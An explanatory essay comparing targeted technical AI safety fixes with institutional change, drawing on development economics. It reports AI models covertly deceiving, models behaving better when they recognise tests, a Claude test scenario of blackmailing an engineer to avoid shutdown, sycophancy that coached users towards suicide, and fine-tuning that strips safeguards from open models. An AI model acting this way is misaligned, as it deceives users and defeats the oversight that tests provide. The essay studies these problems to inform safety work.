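# Targeted technical fixes or institutional change as the route to safe AI

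## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system acts in ways its makers did not intend. People who work on it disagree about what safety mostly depends on. Some work on technical methods, such as better ways to train and test models. Others think companies will use those methods only as far as competition, law and investors give them reason to, so they try to change those incentives. Economists who study poor countries have argued for about two decades over a similar choice, whether to look for single programmes that work or to explain and change the rules that keep a country poor.

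A case from September 2025 shows where the two views differ. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, tried to train deception out of two OpenAI models. They taught the models to read a short set of rules and reason about it before acting. The first rule forbids covert action and strategic deception. A model acts covertly when it deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to a task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions in the model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations that other researchers had built separately from the training material. On conversations resembling everyday ChatGPT use, where the company measured deception differently, the drop was proportionally smaller, from 31.4% to 14.2%.

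Now suppose a rival company reads these results but does not use the method. Its next model is nearly ready, a competitor will launch within the month, and the extra training would delay the release and require another round of tests. The company releases the model, which deceives users more often than it would have with the extra training. What would have made that model safer?

The rival would probably have used a better training method, one that cost almost nothing or worked so well that leaving it out looked reckless. Different rules, such as a law making the company pay for harm its model causes or a required inspection before release, might also have persuaded it to train against deception. But a law requiring every company to do this training would improve safety only as much as the training itself does, and OpenAI had a doubt about its own result. After the training, its models more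 often recognized that they might be in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can make a model's behaviour in a test a poor guide to its behaviour in use. When the team removed such thoughts from a model's written reasoning, covert actions went up. Some of the fall in covert actions to 0.4% may therefore come from models that had become better at spotting tests.

The rival is invented, but real companies face the same pressure. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its own safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions included first confirming that the risks had really changed and publicly admitting the adjustment. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two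 dozen sources who said that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. Staff also accused management of putting the race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), a second-hand account of the same story. People who favour technical work will take this as evidence that the methods of control are not good enough yet, while those who favour new rules will take it as evidence that companies are building such models anyway.

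### Terms

A *technical fix* is a specific method applied to an AI system to make it safer, such as a training technique, a test or a filter. OpenAI's training against deception is one example. A comparable fix in international development is an insecticide-treated net hung over a child's bed to reduce bites from malarial mosquitoes. Many technical fixes aim at *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to act on the goals its developers or users intend it to have. Some make a product safer without changing the model's goals, such as a filter that blocks answers about making nerve agents.

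The economic historian Douglass North used the word *institution* for rules, whereas in everyday speech it covers universities and central banks. In *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (1992), he wrote that institutions consist of formal rules such as laws, informal constraints such as norms and self-imposed codes of conduct, and the way people enforce both. If institutions are the rules of the game, *organizations* such as firms, parties, agencies and schools are the players. In North's example, organizations will invest in becoming better pirates where piracy pays best, and in becoming more productive where productivity pays best. In this vocabulary, OpenAI and a government's AI testing office are both organizations, while the law that tells the office what it may demand, together with the penalty for refusing, is an institution.

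*Institutional change* is a change to the rules, incentives or market structure that determine what companies and governments find worthwhile. North's example from development is the court system. Contracts between strangers are risky when nobody can enforce them, and North held that the difficulty of creating a fairly impartial judiciary had been a critical obstacle for poor countries. Where such courts did develop, people could make agreements across long distances and many years, and could specialize. The AI example is a liability rule that requires developers to compensate people harmed by their models. Courts and liability rules both work by changing what many people expect to gain or lose, so they protect people less directly than a net does.

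North also distinguished institutions by who enforces them. A party may hold itself to a code, the other side may retaliate, or society or the state may step in. OpenAI's framework is a self-imposed code. It is an institution in North's sense, but the company bound by it may also adjust it, whereas courts would enforce a liability rule. Much of the argument about AI policy is about who enforces the rules, since companies' written commitments can closely resemble what their critics demand.

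Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, applies North's definition to the rules by which modules inside one AI system compete for computing resources. This is a way of designing a model, so it counts as a technical fix.

A *frontier developer* is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These companies matter to the institutional argument partly because of *externalities*, costs or benefits that fall on people outside the decision that produced them. When the imaginary rival skips the training, it collects the whole gain from an early launch. If its model then deceives a customer's clients or helps a stranger commit fraud, most of the loss falls on people who had no say. A liability rule is meant to shift that loss back to the company, but it can do so only if the victim can trace the harm to the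 model and the company can still pay.

The last basic term is the *randomized trial*, a study that assigns a treatment at random so that researchers can attribute later differences between groups to the treatment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains the logic with an example about textbooks in *Research to help the world's poor* (2019). Schools with more textbooks tend to have richer parents, so researchers can learn little about the effect of textbooks by comparing these schools with schools that have few. In the 1990s Michael Kremer and his colleagues randomly chose which of a group of needy schools in western Kenya got extra textbooks, so the groups were alike on average at the start. The extra textbooks made no difference to learning, except perhaps for the very best pupils.

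AI researchers can copy a model, train one copy and compare it with an unchanged one, which nobody can do with a school. But they share with the economists the problem of *external validity*, whether a result found in one setting holds in another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, in which a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on close imitations of the test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Training on a much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, did as well on the test and better on an older version of Anthropic's broader assessment, a difference that the test score alone would not have shown.

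### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about technical fixes and institutions often shift between three questions. Why are some places or companies safer or better off than others? What would an additional dollar of funding achieve? Which claims can researchers test rigorously?

Differences can have both proximate and deeper causes. Nunn and Valencia Caicedo (2024) recall that in the late 1990s most economists saw savings and investment as the key to growth. These proximate causes don't explain why one country saves and invests and another does not, and researchers studying institutions tried to find the deeper cause. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance Through Time* (1994), North likewise complained that economists had studied technology and education while ignoring the incentives that determine how much a society invests in either. Similarly, if one AI company's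 model deceives less than another's, the proximate cause is that the company trained it differently, and the deeper cause would be whatever made the company willing to pay for that training.

A donor who knows the deep causes of an outcome still needs to know the *marginal value* of an activity, meaning what one more unit of money or effort would add, as distinct from what the whole activity has contributed. Courts may explain much of a country's wealth, yet another million dollars for judicial reform may achieve nothing because the people who gain from bad courts block it. North expected institutions to change mostly in small steps, since changing more rules creates more losers and so more opposition. Marginal value also depends on what is already in place. In an Indian trial described by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 6% of children in ordinary villages were fully immunized, compared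 with 18% in villages with reliable mobile clinics. Where the clinics also gave families a bag of lentils for vaccinating their children, the figure was 39%, and the cost per vaccination fell from $56 to $28 because the clinics' fixed costs were spread over more children. The lentils added so much for their cost because the clinics were already funded. Similarly, a new AI safety method and a rule requiring companies to use it could each be worth little until the other exists.

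The question about testing concerns what can be known about each approach. Researchers cannot assign constitutions to countries at random, so they have had to infer the effects of national institutions from history, in the best-known case from the death rates of early European settlers. Vaccination clinics are far easier to test. But rules can also be tested rigorously, at least locally. One trial gave some pupils teachers on short contracts, renewable if the teachers did well, and gave others smaller classes with permanently employed teachers. The short contracts, which changed the teachers' incentives, raised test scores significantly, while the smaller classes did not. Some purely technical claims are also hard to test. For example, more tests of the same sort will not settle whether a model that recognizes tests would behave as well outside them.

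Confusing these questions leads to bad arguments on both sides. Someone who says "Trials show that this works, so it is what matters most" is treating an answer about testing as an answer about causes. Someone who says "Incentives are the root of the problem, so work on incentives" is moving from a cause to a spending decision without asking whether anyone can change the incentives, or how much that would cost. A person can consistently think that competition explains most of the unsafe behaviour of AI companies and that the next grant should go to a training method. They could also think that competition is not the main cause and still want the next grant to go to institutional change.

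### Why development economics is the comparison

Two Nobel prizes awarded five years apart have come to symbolize the economists' dispute. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2019*, honoured Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer "for their experimental approach to alleviating global poverty". They broke the problem of poverty into smaller questions, such as how best to improve children's health, and answered them with field experiments. The 2024 prize went to Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson for research on how institutions form and affect a country's wealth. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2024* credits them with showing that the institutions colonizers introduced are one explanation for today's differences in wealth between countries.

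The two prizes are compatible, since the earlier one rewards answers about what works and the later one an answer about why countries differ. The two camps also overlap more than the prizes suggest, because the school experiments led independently to a conclusion about incentives. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concluded from them that extra resources are in general of limited value, while better school governance and holding teachers responsible are cost-effective.

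AI safety has a similar mixture of problems. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds risk management difficult because new capabilities are unpredictable and researchers understand too little about how models work, and also because companies' economic incentives hinder transparency. The evidence on these problems comes from trials of single programmes and attempts to repeat them elsewhere, comparisons between countries, trials that changed rules, economic models, laboratory experiments on AI systems, and the record of how companies have acted on their promises. It makes sense to review each kind of evidence separately, because each tends to be wrong in its own way, and a weakness in cross-country statistics doesn't discredit a laboratory result.

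The economics can only give the AI debate hypotheses, one of which comes from the 2024 prize. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that some countries remain stuck with bad institutions because the rulers who profit from them may promise reform, but nobody has reason to believe them while they stay in control. A frontier developer that gains from racing might have the same problem when it promises to slow down. That hypothesis is worth checking against how developers have behaved, but the colonial record cannot confirm it, partly because a government can bind a company, while most of those rulers answered to no such power.

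Even within economics, results of this sort generalize poorly. Cantoni and Yuchtman, in *Acemoglu, Johnson, and Robinson*, argue that the causal effects the laureates identified depend on the period and circumstances in which they arose. Nunn and Valencia Caicedo doubt that good institutions look the same everywhere. If a rule that worked in one country may fail in another, its success in countries is weak evidence of how it would work in companies, which operate under laws they did not write and replace their main products within months.

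## The dispute among AI safety researchers

Stephen Casper works on both routes to safe AI. His computer science doctorate at MIT was on testing and protecting AI models against people who tamper with their internal workings, and in 2026 Harvard's Kennedy School hired him as a professor of public policy. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, a March 2025 essay, Casper argues that the AI safety community concentrates too much on alignment and should prioritize government capacity, transparency and accountability, and disaster preparedness. He posted the essay on LessWrong, a web forum that many alignment researchers read, and several readers disputed it in the comments.

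### The case for putting institutions first

Casper says that even if every AI system did exactly what its operators intended, this would be enough for safety only if no catastrophe came from systemic effects, meaning harm that arises from many systems and decisions together, and if the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible. He considers both conditions highly uncertain. He argues that if humanity survives the arrival of powerful AI, either some coalition will monopolize the technology or it will spread. He thinks a monopoly is unlikely, since no country dominated the world with nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Once AI has spread, he argues, some frontier developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless, and aligned systems would carry out their intentions as well as anyone else's.

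Systemic effects are harder to picture because nobody intends them. In a June 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Casper agreed with a description in which AI takes over so much of the economy that most people have nothing to bargain with and are in trouble if those who run it ever turn against them. This could happen even if every AI system involved were perfectly aligned.

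So far the argument shows only that alignment is insufficient, which is also true of laws and courts. To rank institutions higher, Casper needs a claim about where catastrophes usually start. Judging from the history of war and engineering disasters, he thinks people following the best safety practices of their day are very unlikely to trigger an AI catastrophe.

Casper gave Shapira three recent examples. In April 2025 a ChatGPT model, GPT-4o, became so sycophantic that it sometimes coached users towards suicide. Later that year Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler, and around the following New Year it let users make undressed images of people without their consent. Casper said that by the end of 2023 researchers understood the first two problems well enough to prevent them, and that xAI could have avoided the third by giving users less permissive access. He expects 10 or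 100 catastrophes caused by someone careless or malicious for every one caused by a well-meaning person using the best methods.

That ratio is a guess. The incidents also involved systems that could do only limited damage, so they are weak evidence about more powerful ones. And experts doing careful work have caused disasters. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, the American thermonuclear test of 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly believed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would stay inert. The fallout killed a disputed number of people and exposed more than a thousand to serious levels of radiation.

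Casper's main comparison is with nuclear technology. He calls the "nuclear alignment" problem virtually solved, since the technology reliably produces energy or destroys cities, whichever its users want. Yet people will live with the danger of nuclear war for the foreseeable future, for institutional reasons. The comparison is a good argument that obedient technology can be very dangerous, but it doesn't show that AI will be as obedient as a warhead, which has no goals. One commenter on the essay complained that Casper had left out the danger alignment research began with, an AI that has its own goals and is indifferent to human survival.

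### Whether better alignment can do harm

Casper also thinks that progress in alignment can increase the danger, by speeding up AI development and making misuse more effective. Nielsen gives the economic version of this argument. He calls much alignment work "market-supplied safety", meaning safety that companies have commercial reasons to provide. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. It makes a chatbot follow instructions and keeps it from embarrassing its maker, as Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay did in 2016 when users taught it to use racial slurs and deny the Holocaust.

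Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when harm reaches customers quickly and they can see it. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on third parties, as with air pollution. He expects many harms from superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to stay hidden for a long time and to be impossible to trace to a single company. If he is right, donors who fund the kind of alignment that sells products are mostly paying for work companies would have funded anyway. This applies less to research that customers wouldn't notice, such as ways to catch a model that behaves well only when tested.

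The claim about speed is harder to check. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the feedback method, defended that work by arguing that the method mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. A critic in the comments replied that the method was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra research money would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Neither man had measured the effect he described. Nielsen sides with the critic and finds Christiano's essay thoughtful but unconvincing.

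Casper made a related argument to Shapira using the Jevons paradox. A more efficient steam engine burns less coal per mile, but because it is cheaper to run, people may use engines so much more that they burn more coal in total. Safer AI might likewise lead companies to deploy more powerful systems more widely.

Total harm is the number of uses multiplied by the average harm per use, so a method that halves the harm per use backfires only if it more than doubles use. OpenAI's training against deception cut o3's rate of covert actions in tests by a factor of about 32, but it cut the rate of deception in conversations resembling everyday use by a factor of only 2.2. Taking those figures at face value, the training would have to multiply use by about 32 to cancel the first improvement, but only by 2.2 to cancel the second. Growth that would have happened anyway doesn't count. Casper finds it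 plausible that safety work already backfires, but he doesn't estimate how much extra use any safety method has caused.

Casper has better evidence that one careful company cannot make everyone safe. In April 2022 OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2. The company filtered the training data, blocked dangerous prompts, kept the model on its own servers and banned abusers. Casper studied the spread of sexual deepfakes and told Shapira that he had never found a community using DALL-E 2 to make them. That August another developer released Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download. Its training data included a lot of pornography from the internet. Deepfake tools built on open models then spread widely, and DALL-E 2's safeguards did almost nothing to stop them.

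Developers of open models can add safeguards too, but users can often remove them. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on the genomes of many species, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. The finished model was very poor at generating human viruses. Nielsen thinks anyone could quickly undo this by training the model further on the missing data, and its makers themselves warned that further training might get around this safeguard. In his technical research, Casper tries to develop safeguards that survive such tampering. He told Shapira that if the field made open models ten times more resistant to it in the next few years, he might consider the technical problems sufficiently solved and move to governance full time.

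### Safety outside the model

Some misuse doesn't require tampering with the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal's email lures someone to a harmful website. The email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. Nothing in the text is malicious, and the website is not part of the model's input. To refuse every phishing request, the model would have to refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's output, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

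*AI safety is not a model property* applies its claim mainly to misuse and less strongly to accidents. It makes an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and it doesn't dismiss aligning models as useless. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of its points but rejects any blanket rule, since some interventions work best on the model and others on the product or its surroundings. The original paper's phishing example, in which the email looks harmless without the fake website it links to, is also less convincing now. An AI agent that builds the website and writes the email has access to both, although a careful criminal could give the two jobs to different models.

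Safety engineers reason similarly about other machines. After a workshop on safety design at MIT, Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objected that people who talk about "AI safety" treat AI as a whole system when it is one component of a system (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, applies this thinking to research itself. In his view, no technical advance is safe by itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. An obedient AI can help its user build a dangerous one. Tools for understanding a model's internals also help developers build the next model faster. Critch asks researchers to work out who will use their results, but he doesn't conclude that they should stop, and he thinks faster development could sometimes make people safer. A researcher can accept all of this and still spend a career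 on making AI obedient, if they fear an AI with its own goals far more than an obedient AI in bad hands.

Nielsen puts the most emphasis on what lies outside the model. He compares aligning a powerful AI to making matches that cannot start a dangerous fire. Societies control fire through building materials, alarms and fire codes, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. He worries that any system with a deep enough understanding of biology or physics will make destructive technologies easier to find, whoever controls it. He had already argued in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that an entirely obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if it served someone like Vladimir Putin or a doomsday cult.

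Nielsen doesn't fit squarely in the institutional camp. When alignment researchers tell him that governance is needed too, he answers that "the structure of reality is not legislated". The defences he has in mind include encrypted screening of DNA orders and wearable devices that detect pathogens. These are technical projects, but they wouldn't be applied to an AI model, and markets have little reason to pay for them. He admits that nobody has a convincing programme for the whole task.

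### What alignment researchers answer

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, began his reply to Casper by asking whom the essay was arguing against. He said he often discusses non-technical obstacles in public, and that practically every researcher he could think of talks about governance and competitive races. The only possible exception he named was Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Another commenter explained that he does technical work because he is best at it, while nearly all of his donations go to AI governance. David Krueger had told colleagues in a 2023 talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, that safety is "not purely a technical problem" and that companies have too little incentive to pay for it because everyone shares the benefit.

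Casper replied that he was judging actions. He wrote that large parts of the community behave as if alignment were enough, including most people who work on overseeing advanced models, on understanding their internals and on deception. Byrnes called this circular, since people chosen because they do technical work will turn out to be doing it. Byrnes is right about individuals, just as a heart surgeon doesn't deny that diet matters by specializing in surgery. Whether the field puts too much into alignment depends on how it divides its money and staff.

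Byrnes's second objection was that without a solution to alignment, people will eventually have a recipe for building ever more powerful systems that don't care whether humans live, and using it will be very profitable. He accepted Casper's claim that a catastrophe probably won't begin with someone following best practice. But he thinks superintelligence will probably cause human extinction. To avoid that, people must either never build it, or both invent adequate safety practices and get everyone who matters to follow them. He considers all three very hard.

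Byrnes illustrated the point with laboratories. Biologists grade containment from level 1 to level 4, the strictest. He complained that the Wuhan Institute of Virology studies potential pandemic viruses at level 2, which he considers inadequate, but in his view level 4 was still worth inventing. He argued that one group should make strict containment cheap and easy to use, another should press laboratories to adopt it, and others should campaign against the riskiest research and guard against terrorists.

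The comparison shows that people ignoring good methods is not a reason to stop developing them. It also suggests that technical work can help with compliance, because a rule is easier to impose when it is easy to obey. But it doesn't settle whether the next researcher should work on technical methods or on institutional change. For example, if level 4 already worked well and laboratories declined to pay for it, a better airlock would be a poor use of money.

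Casper believes that AI is roughly in that position. In his first reply to Byrnes, he had written that people are more likely than not already good enough at alignment. Byrnes told him to write two essays, one announcing that alignment is easy, which Byrnes would reject, and another warning that governance is off track, which he would agree with. Casper answered that strict containment should exist and that he didn't oppose alignment solutions as such, but that frontier companies and their allies give alignment more attention than its usefulness deserves.

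Byrnes's advice was sound, because Casper's conclusion depends heavily on the claim that belongs in the first essay, that present methods are nearly good enough. If they are inadequate, everything he writes about reckless developers is a reason to work on rules and methods together rather than to move people from methods to rules. By 2026 Casper had gone further, telling Shapira he was pretty sure he would press a button to halt research on making superintelligent systems follow their creators' goals. He exempted work that removes dangerous abilities from models, including his own research.

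Another reader objected to the idea of a never-ending struggle. This commenter argued that the prospects for coordination and institution-building will change completely once people can control or align AI systems far more competent than themselves, because greater intelligence can solve most coordination problems. Present institutional troubles would then matter for a few decades at most. During that time humanity would hand control to some more capable successor, and ensuring that it shares human preferences is largely a technical problem.

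Casper suspected that this view assumed a small regime would take over from normal institutions. He thinks this is unlikely, and he warned that people can use such expectations to justify harmful acts. The commenter denied making that assumption and compared the coming change to the way democracy and the internet altered how governments work.

More intelligence would help where people coordinate badly because they misunderstand one another or cannot check who is cheating, but it would help less where they already understand the situation well. The rulers in Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson's account had clever advisers, but their promises of reform failed because they kept the power to break them. A very capable AI might design a binding agreement, but those who profit from the present arrangement, and who might own the AI, would still have to accept it.

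### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about how hard alignment will become. Shapira recalls Critch saying that it will be easy, and Casper thinks a developer that uses every available safeguard can already deploy systems responsibly, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2. Byrnes expects future AI to differ from today's in ways that make alignment much harder. DALL-E 2 is weak evidence against him because an image generator pursues no plans that it could hide. OpenAI's work on deception is closer to what he fears, but the models' awareness of being evaluated left the size of the improvement uncertain. The training may have worked well, but Casper's word "sufficiently" is hard to defend for a property that developers cannot yet measure reliably.

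The two sides also differ on how far companies will adopt good methods without outside pressure, and Casper's own examples support both views. He told Shapira that every other company seemed to do reasonably well at avoiding the failure that hit GPT-4o, which suggests that most developers use known safeguards when a failure would be public and embarrassing. Stable Diffusion and Grok suggest that a few won't. Nielsen thinks that Musk may be seeking customers who want an edgier product, in which case weaker filters would help his business. Ordinary harms depend mostly on what the typical company does, since it serves most of the users. But if any one developer could cause a catastrophe, the most careless one matters most, and a better method won't reduce that risk if that developer refuses to use it.

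Companies may also prefer not to know how their models can be misused. A developer that finds its model using offensive language can retrain it and avoid bad press. If it discovers that criminals can use the model for hacking in ways it cannot prevent, it must either release the model knowing the risk or hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that developers have little reason to look hard for such misuse, which would be true even if alignment were easy, and they recommend that outsiders lead the search.

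The dispute also concerns whether one period will decide the outcome. Casper calls himself "anti-timelines" because he rejects asking how many years remain until some critical moment. He expects a stretch of raised risk but no dramatic peak, and he thinks that surviving any particular decade will be weak evidence about the next. A 10% risk of catastrophe concentrated in one decade is almost the same in total as a risk of 0.2% a year for fifty years, since 1 − 0.998^50 is about 0.095. Both are close to Casper's own estimate of the danger, 5% to 10%. In the first case, work that takes effect after the decade comes too late. In the second, about four-fifths of the risk remains after the first decade, so lasting institutions matter much more. Nielsen also expects a long struggle, in which civilization must solve the alignment problem "over and over again", and any successors to humanity would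 face it with successors of their own.

Shapira thinks the real disagreement is about whether people will be able to try again after AI fails. Engineers usually learn from failure. De Havilland strengthened its Comet, the first commercial jet, after fatal mid-air break-ups, and accidents became rarer. Casper expects AI to allow this kind of learning, while Shapira thinks nobody will be able to try again if a superintelligence escapes control. Casper answered that even a sudden takeover would probably begin with someone ignoring known safeguards, so better practice would still have prevented it. He again assumes that those safeguards would have worked. If Shapira is right, rules that improve only after accidents will fail, as will alignment methods that need several attempts. Limits imposed in advance could still help, and both men would welcome a treaty to slow AI development.

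## Randomized trials of single programmes in poor countries

Since the late 1990s, development economists have gathered much of their evidence about poverty by testing one programme at a time in randomized trials. If a programme fails in fifty villages, the damage is usually small, and researchers can test something else the next year.

### How a lottery measures an effect

Suppose a charity can afford to run a farming programme in two of four villages. Without the programme, the average household would earn $20 a month in the first village, $30 in the second, $40 in the third and $50 in the fourth. With it, every household would earn $10 more. The charity doesn't know any of this, because it will see each village either with the programme or without it, never both.

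Suppose a charity runs a programme that raises average household earnings by $10 in two of four villages. If villages compete for places and the two richest win, households there will earn $55 on average and households elsewhere $25, so the charity will think the programme adds $30. If it draws lots instead, each of the six possible pairs of villages is equally likely to be chosen.

| Usual incomes in the winning villages | Average with programme | Average in the other two | Estimated effect |
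|---|---|---|---|
| $20 and $30 | $35 | $45 | −$10 |
| $20 and $40 | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| $20 and $50 | $45 | $35 | $10 |
| $30 and $40 | $45 | $35 | $10 |
| $30 and $50 | $50 | $30 | $20 |
| $40 and $50 | $55 | $25 | $30 |

The six estimates average $10, the true effect, so economists call the method unbiased, but any one draw can be far off. The last row is the same pair that won the competition. *Randomization in the tropics revisited* (Angus Deaton, 2019) uses a similar four-village example to show that random choice doesn't guarantee similar groups. Such lopsided draws become rare with hundreds of villages, and researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they found.

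Random assignment occasionally produces groups whose outcomes differ widely by chance. Ravallion's *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?* (2018) describes a Danish trial in which researchers randomly divided 860 elderly people into two groups and treated neither. After 18 months, the groups' death rates differed by an amount expected by chance about three times in a thousand.

### Assets, training and cash for the poorest

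BRAC, a large Bangladeshi charity, designed the "graduation" programme to help the poorest households in a village start earning from small businesses. Each household receives an asset of its choice, such as goats, chickens or goods to trade. It also gets training, regular coaching visits, and food or cash for some months so that it doesn't have to sell or eat the animals. Most versions add a savings account and some health education.

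In *A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2015) tested the package on 10,495 households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. They surveyed the households twice, first when the programme ended after about two years and again about a year later. In India only 52% of the households that won the lottery took part. Some of the others refused because they thought the charity wanted to convert them to Christianity. The researchers still counted all the winners as the programme group, since families that accept such an offer may differ from those that refuse it.

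The researchers reported effects in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out a result is, so that unlike outcomes could be compared. They used the spread among households without the programme. When the programme ended, consumption was 0.12 standard deviations higher, a gain of $4.55 per person a month over the control group's $78.80, in dollars adjusted for local prices. An index of income and revenue was 0.38 standard deviations higher. A year later the gain in consumption was the same size, but the gain in income had fallen to 0.27. Small early improvements in physical health and in women's say over household decisions had shrunk so much that chance could explain them. In a separate trial of BRAC's own programme in Bangladesh, households were still consuming more two years after the support ended.

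Banerjee and colleagues put the benefits at 133% of the costs in Ghana and 433% in India, with Peru, Pakistan and Ethiopia in between and a loss in Honduras. These ratios assume that the gains in the third year last forever. By that year, the gains had not yet covered the costs in any country. Indian households had gained about $945 each in consumption and household goods, while the programme had cost $1,455 per household. After that, the Indian gains could shrink by up to 31% a year and still cover the cost, but in Ghana a decline of 1.8% a year would eliminate the surplus. The Indian programme was therefore a good investment even if its gains faded quickly, while the case for the Ghanaian one depended on gains lasting almost undiminished through years that nobody had yet observed.

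The loss in Honduras may have occurred because most households there received chickens, and many of the birds died of disease. The researchers offered this explanation but warned that it is dangerous to rationalize a result afterwards. They also couldn't say which parts of the package were necessary, because they tested it as a whole. Households in Ethiopia's control group already got food aid through a government scheme, yet the programme had its strongest results there, so the food and cash cannot explain everything. It would be useful to know how much the coaching matters, since in Ghana training and supervision cost about four times as much as the assets and food together.

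### Worm pills in Kenyan schools

Intestinal worms spread through soil that contains human faeces, so treating one child also protects others. If researchers gave pills to half the children in a class, the other half would become healthier too, and comparing the two halves would understate the pills' effect.

Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer therefore compared whole schools. In 1998 a charity began a deworming project in 75 primary schools in Busia, in western Kenya, where more than 90% of children had worms. The charity didn't have the money or staff to start everywhere at once. The researchers listed the schools by area and enrolment and put every third school in the same group. One group started treatment in 1998, the second in 1999 and the last in 2001, so children in the first two groups got about 2.4 more years of treatment on average than those in the last. In the first two years,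 absence from the treated schools fell by a quarter. Infections also fell among untreated children, including some in other schools up to four kilometres away.

*Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 84% of the sample of former pupils two decades after the project began. In the combined surveys from 15 and 20 years after treatment, people from the early schools consumed 14% more, or $305 a year, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to about $617. Their individual earnings were 6.5% higher, a difference that chance could easily produce.

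The results also differed by age. Former pupils who had been over 12 at the start consumed $886 a year more than their counterparts in the late schools. Younger ones consumed $179 less, though that could be chance. The researchers had said in advance that they would compare the age groups, but expected little difference by then. They suggest that many older children in the late schools left before getting any pills, and that early treatment kept older children in education longer. Neither explanation is established. Women gained less income than men, even though they had gained more schooling.

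These uncertain gains still make a strong case for the pills, which cost less than a dollar per child a year. Hamory and colleagues calculate that a gain of $7.99 a year would give a 10% return, and estimate the actual return at 37%. Deworming would remain a good buy in a place with as many worms as Busia even if the true effect were a small fraction of their estimate.

Aiken and colleagues, a team of epidemiologists, re-analysed the data behind the early results and found no evidence that treatment helped neighbouring schools or raised attendance overall. Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2014) replied in *Estimating deworming school participation impacts and externalities in Kenya* that the re-analysis had given heavy weight to a very imprecise estimate for schools three to six kilometres away, and that the resulting noise had obscured the other effects.

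A parallel argument concerned children's health. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* recounts how several reviews from Cochrane, which pools medical trials, found no average benefit from treating all children, while another team pooled more of the trials and did find one. The latest estimates of the effect on weight are almost identical: 0.11 kg from Cochrane (margin of error −0.01 to 0.24) and 0.13 kg from the other team (0.03 to 0.24). Only Cochrane's range includes zero, and only just, so the two sides were arguing mainly about how to describe nearly the same number. Croke, Hamory and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis and public policy*, again found significant health benefits, but their team included Kremer and Miguel, who had their own earlier work to defend.

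Donors have to make decisions before this argument is settled. GiveWell, which recommends charities, initially thought deworming might raise incomes by about 1%. The Kenyan data suggested about 10%, and GiveWell settled on 1.4%, in effect counting 13% of the measured gain. SoGive, another charity evaluator, reports in *Economic losers* that GiveWell still rated deworming 12 to 19 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. SoGive lowered the figure to 6 to 10 times, partly because some dewormed children may earn more as adults at other people's expense.

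### Effects on neighbours and prices

Cash transfers raise a similar worry. If recipients bid up the price of food, their neighbours could end up poorer, and a trial comparing the two groups would overstate the benefit to recipients. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, tested this in 653 Kenyan villages. They gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in randomly chosen villages. The money came to over 15% of the local economy's annual output, so if cash transfers raise prices, they should have done so here.

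The recipients consumed and owned more. Households and firms that received nothing also gained substantially, and prices hardly rose. Egger and colleagues estimate a multiplier of 2.5, meaning each dollar given out raised local economic activity by about $2.50. Comparing recipients with their neighbours would have missed much of that benefit.

### Choosing between plausible programmes

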